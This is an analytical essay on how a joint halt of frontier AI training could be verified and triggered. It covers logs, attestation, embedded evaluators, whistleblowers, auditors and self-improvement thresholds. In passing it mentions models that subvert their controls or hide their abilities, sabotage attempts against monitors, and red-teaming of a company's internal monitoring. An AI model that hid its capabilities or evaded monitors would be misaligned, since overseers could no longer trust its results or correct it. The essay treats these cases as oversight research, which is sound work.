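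These methods expose little to rivals, but they mostly show that a data center exists and is busy. A developer that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers, so its electricity use may hardly change. Training can also be spread across distant sites, as in 2024, when the startup Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers across three continents. That model was far smaller than frontier models, but a larger run of this kind would leave no single building for a satellite to find.

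Smaller experiments on a few hundred chips leave almost no trace outside the company, although researchers use them to find the methods that improve the next large run. Internal use of a model is no easier to detect, because it runs on the same machines that serve customers. When a developer moves work elsewhere, another party, usually a cloud provider, has evidence of it.

### Reports from cloud and chip suppliers

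A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because it bills for them. If providers had to report this to an auditor, a developer could not simply halt a run in its own data center and restart it in a rented one. Chip makers could also report their sales, which would show whether a developer was buying more chips during a halt.

Suppliers already have the raw information but do not yet report it for this purpose. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. Such a rule would not cover chips a developer already owns, and a supplier's bill does not show whether the customer was training a model or using one. A developer could also rent computing power through a subsidiary or a small provider abroad.

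These reports would be sensitive because a rival could estimate the size of Anthropic's next model from the number of chips it rents. Google, as one of Anthropic's suppliers, already knows part of that number, but OpenAI does not, so the reports should go only to an auditor.

### Logs of computing use

On most large clusters, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips and records who started each job, when, and on how many chips. An auditor with these logs could see small experiments that outsiders cannot. The auditor could also check that the logs are complete by comparing them with the cluster's total capacity. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours a week (one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour). If the logs account for only 16 million, the developer would have to show that the other 800,000 went to repairs or idle time.

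The main weakness is that the developer writes the logs. It might label an experiment as customer service or leave a group of chips off the register. Depositing a hash of each day's log with the auditor would prevent the developer from secretly rewriting it later, much as Certificate Transparency does for website certificates, but the original entries could still be false.

Auditors could also use logs to verify a halt on internal use, provided that the rule is simple. If the rule banned using a new model for AI research, an auditor would have to judge the purpose of every request. If it instead barred all staff outside a named safety team from using the model for 14 days, the auditor would only have to check that nobody else used it. The stricter rule restricts the company more but leaves much less room for dispute.

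Schedulers are ordinary technology, though no developer is known to have used one to prove a halt to its rivals. Their logs are among the most revealing records a developer has, because the size and timing of its experiments could show a competitor which ideas are working.

### Hardware-based attestation

Attestation relies less on the developer's word. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with the key. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If someone loads training software on a machine registered only for serving customers, the hash will not match any on the list. Rivals learn almost nothing, since the auditor does not need to see the model or the data.

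This technology is sold mainly to customers who want assurance that a cloud provider cannot read their data. Nobody is known to have used it to show that a whole fleet of AI chips had stopped training. It does not cover chips outside the register, and showing that a chip is running an approved program proves very little if that program can run any code.

Physical tampering can also defeat attestation. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated the TEE.fail attack, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that certain Intel processors use for attestation. They showed that this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine. An outside intruder might not get that access, but a developer cheating on a halt would probably own the data center. Verifiers would therefore need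 cameras, seals or inspections in addition to attestation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting the speed of the connections between chips. Large training runs need fast connections because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, while serving a customer takes only a small group of chips. A limit could block large runs while still letting developers serve customers, and manufacturers could probably build it with existing technology. However, the limit is designed around pretraining. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into having a model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Small experiments would fit within the limit.

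Both 2025 papers mainly catalog proposals. The first describes six layers of verification, from features built into chips to whistleblower programs, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. Chip attestation, satellite surveys, distributed training and the attack on attestation all work in some form today. Engineers have not yet combined the defensive methods into a system that could verify a halt at a large developer, so nobody knows how often such a system would fail.

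### Embedded evaluators

People can notice things that devices are not designed to detect. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step toward making any pacing commitment verifiable. These evaluators would check that a company keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also could not show whether a developer had stopped training, because testing a model that is ready for release provides no information about the next one.

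The nonprofit METR, which assesses frontier models, has the broadest access so far. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The fullest account of the terms is a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

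The contract excludes customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it excludes architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, and because it seldom matters for assessing risk. Architecture could matter more during a halt, because a developer might improve it to keep advancing without a large training run, and evaluators who cannot see it would probably miss the change.

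METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may then say publicly how much access it had and whether it thought a redaction was justified. It used this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

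OpenAI's terms are narrower, although Altman had also promised employee-like access. The company chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. METR might notice if that run continued after a halt, but its assignment does not include looking for a second, undeclared run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls placed on them.

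*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a pilot that gives staff of the nonprofit Transluce six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models and selected evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can redact confidential information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Under such terms, the rivals in a joint halt would learn nothing about internal-only models, which matter most for recursive self-improvement.

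In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responds to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The law also did not require OpenAI to admit anyone.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has solved the problem of who pays for evaluation. Anthropic is funding the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, but says the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, neither of which is available yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic, as the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic is discussing a trial in which nonprofits such as METR would fund some of the work themselves. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies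 only computing power, equipment and office space.

Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, who see confidential records and talk to staff, and whom a bank cannot choose or dismiss. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The legislation Amodei proposed in November could fix the first problem, but the second would require conflict-of-interest rules like those for accountants.

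Bank supervisors can see a problem and fail to stop it, even when they have legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to act. An evaluator who discovers secret training would need to report it to someone who can impose a penalty.

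There is some evidence that access helps. In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but after reading the unredacted version, it concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. METR also reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

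In both cases, the companies had invited people to look for weaknesses. A developer breaking a halt would be trying to mislead evaluators, and nobody has published a test of how well they perform against a developer doing that. In one fairly cheap test, a few executives could authorize a harmless but forbidden experiment, tell nobody else, and measure how long the evaluators took to find it. Every developer could repeat this test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

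Ajeya Cotra thinks the science of auditing is less developed than the talk about it suggests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies do not make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify. This is a serious problem for a release condition, which may require a judgment that a model is safe, but less so for the halt itself. An auditor with the right records could determine whether a claim such as "We have trained no model on more than 500 chips since March 1" is true.

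### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees know what an experiment is for, which may not be clear from a log. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that outside researchers learn what they are missing by talking to employees. But Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantial conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. The team also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees would probably mention an unannounced project. OpenAI says the team can ask to speak to more people.

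Information from conversations with employees may also be hard to use. Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In a joint halt, a refusal to confirm that training had stopped would rightly worry the other members.

Whistleblowers can report things that an auditor has no permission to see. They are also the most likely source of information about work hidden at another company. Suppose 20 people know about a secret project, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that someone reports it is 33% in the first month and 91% within six months. The real chances are unknown, and they may not be independent, because colleagues who own shares in the company may all stay silent for the same reason.

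Legal protection for whistleblowers is incomplete. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees whose job is to manage the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who merely ran a forbidden experiment might not qualify, and breaking a private pact is not necessarily illegal. A joint halt could require each member to promise not to retaliate and to let any employee contact the auditor in confidence, so that employees could disclose trade secrets to the auditor without revealing them to rivals.

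### Checking without passing on secrets

All the best methods require someone to see information that competitors must not see. A shared auditor could confirm that each developer had stopped while keeping the evidence from the others. METR has already done something similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. This shows that four rivals will give the same outsider access to unreleased models, although METR was not verifying a halt.

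To verify a halt, the auditor could assign a separate team to each developer. The teams would apply the same definitions and study each developer's logs on its own premises and computers, so that no raw data left the building. On the same day each month, every member would receive one of three answers about each of the others: no breach found, breach found, or unable to tell. The report would contain no chip counts, test scores or release dates. A developer that refused access would be reported as "unable to tell", and continued refusal could count as a breach under the agreement.

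Anthropic's contract already partly creates such a barrier by separating the six evaluators from METR's other staff. But this separation also makes it harder for teams to share what they find. If the team at company A discovers a way of hiding experiments, the team at company B should look for it too. Someone at the auditor would have to pass on the method without revealing which company it came from, which may be difficult with only four companies.

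A shared auditor also lowers one of the two main antitrust risks, the exchange of sensitive information. Competitors that know each other's capacity and future products can coordinate prices or launches, so courts may treat the exchange itself as evidence of collusion. If the auditor reports only whether each developer is complying, rivals learn little that they could use this way, and their executives have less reason to meet. The auditor does not reduce the other risk, which comes from the promise to stop.

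An auditor that held every developer's secrets would attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A foreign intelligence service would be more capable, which is another reason to leave the data with the developers.

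### A developer that stops the large run but not the small ones

Suppose a halt forbids all training except approved safety research. A developer with 100,000 chips stops a training run that was using 60,000 of them and assigns those chips to customers. It secretly continues capability experiments on 2,000 chips and labels the experiments in its logs as customer work. They use less than 3 of the site's 140 megawatts.

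An auditor who only adds up chip-hours will find nothing missing. Suppose the auditor also inspects what 50 randomly chosen chips are doing each week, at random times. If 2% of chip-hours go to forbidden experiments, the chance that at least one check falls on such an experiment is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, in the first week and 98% within four weeks. If inspectors recognize a disguised experiment only half the time, the chances of detection are 39% and 87%.

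| Method | Would it notice the small experiments? | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity demand | No, because customer demand varies by more than 2% | Never |
| Chip suppliers | No, because the developer already has the chips | Never |
| Cloud providers | Only if the developer rents the chips, and the bill would not show their purpose | Perhaps a month |
| Logs without spot checks | No, if the labels are false | Never |
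| Logs with 50 spot checks a week | Very probably | One to four weeks |
| Attestation on every chip | Yes, if the chips are registered for customer service only | Minutes to hours |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Probably, through meetings, messages and code | Days to weeks |
| Evaluators limited to chosen models and staff | Probably not | Perhaps never |
| Whistleblowers | Possibly | Unpredictable |

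The times for evaluators are estimates because nobody has measured them. Spot checks should meet the two-to-six-month deadline from the earlier game theory example if the auditor has a complete list of chips. If the developer rents 2,000 chips abroad through an undeclared subsidiary, spot checks will not find them, and the other members would depend on the cloud provider or a whistleblower to report them.

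A developer could also exploit the exception for safety research by describing a capability experiment as safety work, since researchers often train small models to study alignment. Its logs would be accurate except for the experiment's purpose. Attestation would not reveal the difference, because the same training software would have to be approved for both kinds of work. One remedy is to give safety research its own limited group of chips and have the auditor review each experiment's plan and results. Some of those results would still help advance capabilities, and the auditor would have to decide how much of that to allow.

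## Measuring self-improvement: what could trigger a halt

Before an auditor can confirm that a developer has stopped, somebody must decide that it is time to stop. That decision is unusually hard for recursive self-improvement, because AI takes over research gradually and people could lose control of it without an accident to alert them.

A good trigger is reached before the danger arrives, since a halt that begins after a model has built a better successor is too late. It means the same thing at every company, so that one developer does not stop while a rival at the same stage continues. It relies on a measurement that a developer cannot easily change without changing its actual work, and that someone outside the company can check. The trigger also needs to be exact, because cooperation in the Magdeburg experiments collapsed when students no longer knew where the threshold was.

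### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, compared with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

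OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, sets its Critical level for self-improvement much higher. A model reaches that level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent," or if for several months in a row it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for automating research and another for accelerating it, but gives no figure for the acceleration.

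| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice as fast, observed or expected | The fastest extended progress without much help from AI |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Five times as fast, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | "Any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI," at about the same cost | "Substantially" faster | "Historical rates" |

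If AI doubled the rate of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would meet its threshold, OpenAI would be well short of Critical, and Google DeepMind would have to decide what "substantially" means. A pact that relied on each company's own threshold would therefore stop them at different times. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google DeepMind lists both of its levels as "not reached" for Gemini 4 Argon, and estimates about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching one by late 2027.

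Even a numerical measure can be ambiguous. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "doubling" meant doubling the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers. The difference is large. In the policy's example, training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computation still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years.

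In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extends this reasoning to researchers, who need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing matter equally, and computing power stays the same, the pace of research rises with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labor. If AI only quadrupled the researchers' labor, algorithms would improve twice as fast, and overall progress in Anthropic's example would be 1.5 times as fast. A company could therefore truthfully report a large gain in productivity without meeting the threshold.

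### Anthropic's announcement of November 10

Anthropic had been close to its threshold for months. In February it admitted that ruling out an earlier version required assessments "more subjective than we would like." Its public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI that was still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that Anthropic might plausibly have exceeded two overall. The evaluator METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

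In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended filing that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress." Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

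It makes sense for a trigger to count expected acceleration, since waiting to observe a doubling could mean halting too late. But this makes the decision depend on a private forecast. A company that wanted to continue could forecast slightly slower progress, and its rivals would struggle to prove it wrong.

No halt followed automatically. The policy links the threshold to stronger security, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments and outside review of risk reports. Anthropic promises to delay work only if it clearly leads the field. Three weeks later, Amodei announced the delay in training and a waiting period for new models, which he presented as first steps toward the legislation he wants. A joint halt would need a threshold at which companies must stop.

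### Code written by AI

The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but a poor measure of further progress toward self-improvement. At Anthropic it had passed 80% by May 2026, so it has little room to rise as AI moves from writing code to choosing experiments. A developer could also change the figure by having its model write more tests or by counting lines differently.

Research can speed up less than code output does. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI did the coding instantly, the researcher would work at most twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR and his readers discuss this bottleneck in connection with Anthropic's code output. They also consider whether easier coding mainly lets people test more ideas, in which case some of the extra code contributes very little.

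Anthropic has also asked employees how much faster AI makes them. According to Cotra, its staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions an earlier survey, asking what exactly employees had to estimate and how long they spent on their answers. METR (2026) thought a survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence because its sample was small and its questions were coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." Such a survey would be even less reliable as a trigger for a halt, because employees would know that a high answer could stop their work.

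A broader count of the research tasks AI can do might be more useful. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than 60 tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current models automate it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An auditor could use the same task list at every company, but someone would have to weight the tasks. Choosing which experiment to run, for example, should count for more than formatting its results.

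### The length of tasks

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that the record rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

The length of tasks that a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long they take people, comes closer to a good trigger because an outsider can run the same tasks on every company's models. It also rises steadily enough to give some warning. But a model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks may be far from able to run a month-long research project, and most of the test tasks have clear answers, unlike much research.

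The measurement is also becoming harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A task that takes an expert several weeks is expensive to write, and few experts will spend that long just to provide a comparison. The test may therefore become least precise near the level at which a halt should start.

### Tests of automated research

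Evaluators can instead ask a model to do the research. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents now make progress in many such tests, but the tests cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

Open-ended research is harder to test. Once a discovery is public, it may be in later models' training data, so evaluators need a supply of good unpublished research. The article's two case studies used such work. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to investigate the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

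These tests measure the dangerous ability more directly than a count of code does, but they are slow, cover very few problems, and are reliable only if the developer doesn't train its model to do badly on them. Their main weakness as a trigger is that they test whether AI can replace researchers. AI that only makes researchers much faster could bring the danger closer while failing every test. METR similarly objected that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

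### The speed of capability gains

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to measure acceleration from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

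The main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

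METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

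Readers cannot check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which it said were meant to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If that is right, the best evidence that a company has met a trigger may also help its rivals meet it. This is another reason for a joint halt to rely on a shared auditor.

With a threshold of two, the same data could produce a clear "no" at 1.1 or a clear "yes" at 2.9, so members must agree on the calculation in advance. They would also need a common index. According to *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

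Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI automating research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and began using more reinforcement learning. A related Epoch AI analysis found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently for the same reason. A trigger set at double the previous rate would have nearly caused a halt because of a new technique that people had invented. Anthropic's requirement that automation plausibly explain the doubling avoids this kind of false alarm, but it means someone must also judge whether the explanation is plausible.

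### Training computation and pretraining loss

A limit on the computation in a training run is especially useful because a developer can calculate how much the run will use before it begins. California's 2025 law uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a trigger at 10^26 would have missed them.

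Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to capability growth in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation Anthropic's models needed. A fixed limit on computation therefore allows more capable models every year. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting the total computation a company uses for research could work better than limiting a single training run.

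In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that takes better algorithms into account. He suggested that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4.

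He published results for 13 OpenAI models, tested on text from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. This may be an early sign of accelerating research, but it could also partly reflect the test itself. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact.

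Loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Developers that agreed to limit loss would have good reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

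Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a developer could cheat. A capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would assign zero probability to any word containing Z. An auditor would catch something so crude, but subtler changes to the data or the training objective might look like legitimate research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the proposal if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They think such a party could also assemble a single set of test text to use for every company.

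### A clock instead of a threshold

Developers can avoid much of this measurement by making a new model wait before it may help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay stops a new model from immediately improving the next generation.

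A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If a developer needs six months to go from one model to the next and makes no useful progress while it waits, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 8%. If AI shortens the cycle to one month, the same wait lengthens it by 47%.

| Time to build the next model without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
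| 180 days | 194 days | 240 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 74 to 90 days | 104 to 120 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 67 days | 97 days |

In the 30-day row, the higher figures assume no progress during the wait, and the lower ones assume older models complete 16 days' worth of the work in that time. Any wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the models they already have.

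The rule still needs a definition of "helping." Writing training code for the next model clearly counts. Producing its training data, grading its answers and proposing experiments should also count, since each uses the new model's abilities to build its successor. Answering a researcher's questions about travel expenses should not count, but answering a question about statistics might.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same difficulty in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which proposes a definition for rules that limit computing power. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they want a definition that holds even if companies relabel their work. For a waiting period, this suggests banning every use by people who build models, with a short list of exceptions for safety work.

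A developer could avoid a loosely written rule in several ways:

- It could use a nearly finished version of the model before the clock starts.
- It could release many small updates and describe none of them as a new model.
- It could train an older model on the new one's answers, then let the older model do the research.
- It could treat a capability experiment as safety work.

To prevent this, the clock could start when an auditor registers the finished model, and the ban could cover its outputs and any model trained on them. The auditor could also treat a series of updates as a new model once their combined gain on a common test passed a fixed amount. That would require some measurement again, but a mistake would matter much less, because it would affect a few weeks rather than start or prevent a full halt.

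Larsen and colleagues warn that waiting periods also build up unused capability. A developer that abandons the rule can immediately use the models it has held back and recover much of the lost time. Waiting periods slow self-improvement as long as companies observe them, but they don't specify when companies should stop altogether.

### One developer, three triggers

At a hypothetical developer, AI writes 80% of the code in January, and the share people write falls by half every four months. The developer's best model can complete 12-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, and the task length it can handle at that rate doubles every four months. Its capability score rises by one point a month until the start of March, when the pace jumps to 2.5 points a month because AI is doing more of the research. At the start of September, the developer has a model that can run the whole research process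 without people.

Suppose that three agreements each use a different trigger:

| Trigger | When it starts a halt | Compared with the danger in September |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the code | May | Four months early |
| A model completes 40-hour tasks half the time | August | One month early |
| The score has risen twice as much as usual over the past 12 months | November | Two months late |

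Although progress more than doubled in March, the capability trigger is late because the 12-month total still includes months of ordinary progress. At the new pace, the total takes eight months to reach 24 points, twice the usual 12. A three-month total would reach twice its usual figure by May, but it would also do so if one unusually good model added four points in a single month and progress then returned to normal.

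The code trigger looks best here only because of the dates in the example. If the developer's AI wrote excellent code but never learned to choose experiments, that trigger would still halt work in May, even though the danger would never have come.

### False alarms and missed alarms

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic took almost four months to announce this. Nothing terrible happened in that time, but under a joint halt, its rivals would have spent those months assuming that nobody had reached the trigger.

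A false alarm wastes money and time, but missing a real danger may cause harm that can't be undone, which is a reason for a sensitive trigger. But companies that have stopped several times for nothing will start to ignore the agreement or leave it. Combining measures can help. Suppose each of three measures has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year and a 70% chance of catching a real danger in time, independently of the others. If any one of them can trigger a halt, members catch 97% of real dangers but have a 27% chance of a false alarm each year. If at least two must agree, members catch 78% of real dangers and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3%. In practice the measures would not be independent, since a model that hides its abilities could mislead all of them.

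The response could also become stricter as the evidence grows. Reaching the threshold on one measure might trigger a 30-day investigation, during which nobody could use new models for research, and reaching it on a second could trigger a full halt. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could require milder precautions.

### When to resume, and who decides

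The measure that triggers a halt is usually a bad guide to when it should end. A halt slows capability gains by design, so a rule that lifted it when the pace of progress returned to normal would lift it almost immediately, although no one would be any safer. If the rule instead required the length of tasks that models can complete to fall back below a threshold, the halt would never end, because existing models do not get worse.

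A release condition should instead measure how well people can control the models they want to build. Pachocki has proposed limits that would stay in place until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone," but he has not defined that milestone. Anthropic's policy calls for a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so the outcome depends largely on who judges the argument. A more exact condition might require monitors to catch a fixed share of sabotage attempts planted by an outside team. Every developer would then face the same test, although passing it would not prove that a model was safe.

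Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer currently make the final decision about its risk assessments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for continuing relies heavily on risks from other developers. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In a joint halt this would be nearly essential, because no company would trust its rivals to judge their own safety arguments.

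The adjudicator would also have to decide quickly. METR's team worked at Anthropic for 78 days. In the hypothetical example, the task-length trigger gave one month's warning, so a 78-day investigation would have ended after the danger arrived. Embedded evaluators could work faster because they would already know the company, and the agreement could bar the use of new models in research until the evaluators had reached a decision. A 60-day wait would be too short for an investigation as long as METR's, while a 90-day wait would leave 12 days to act on the result.
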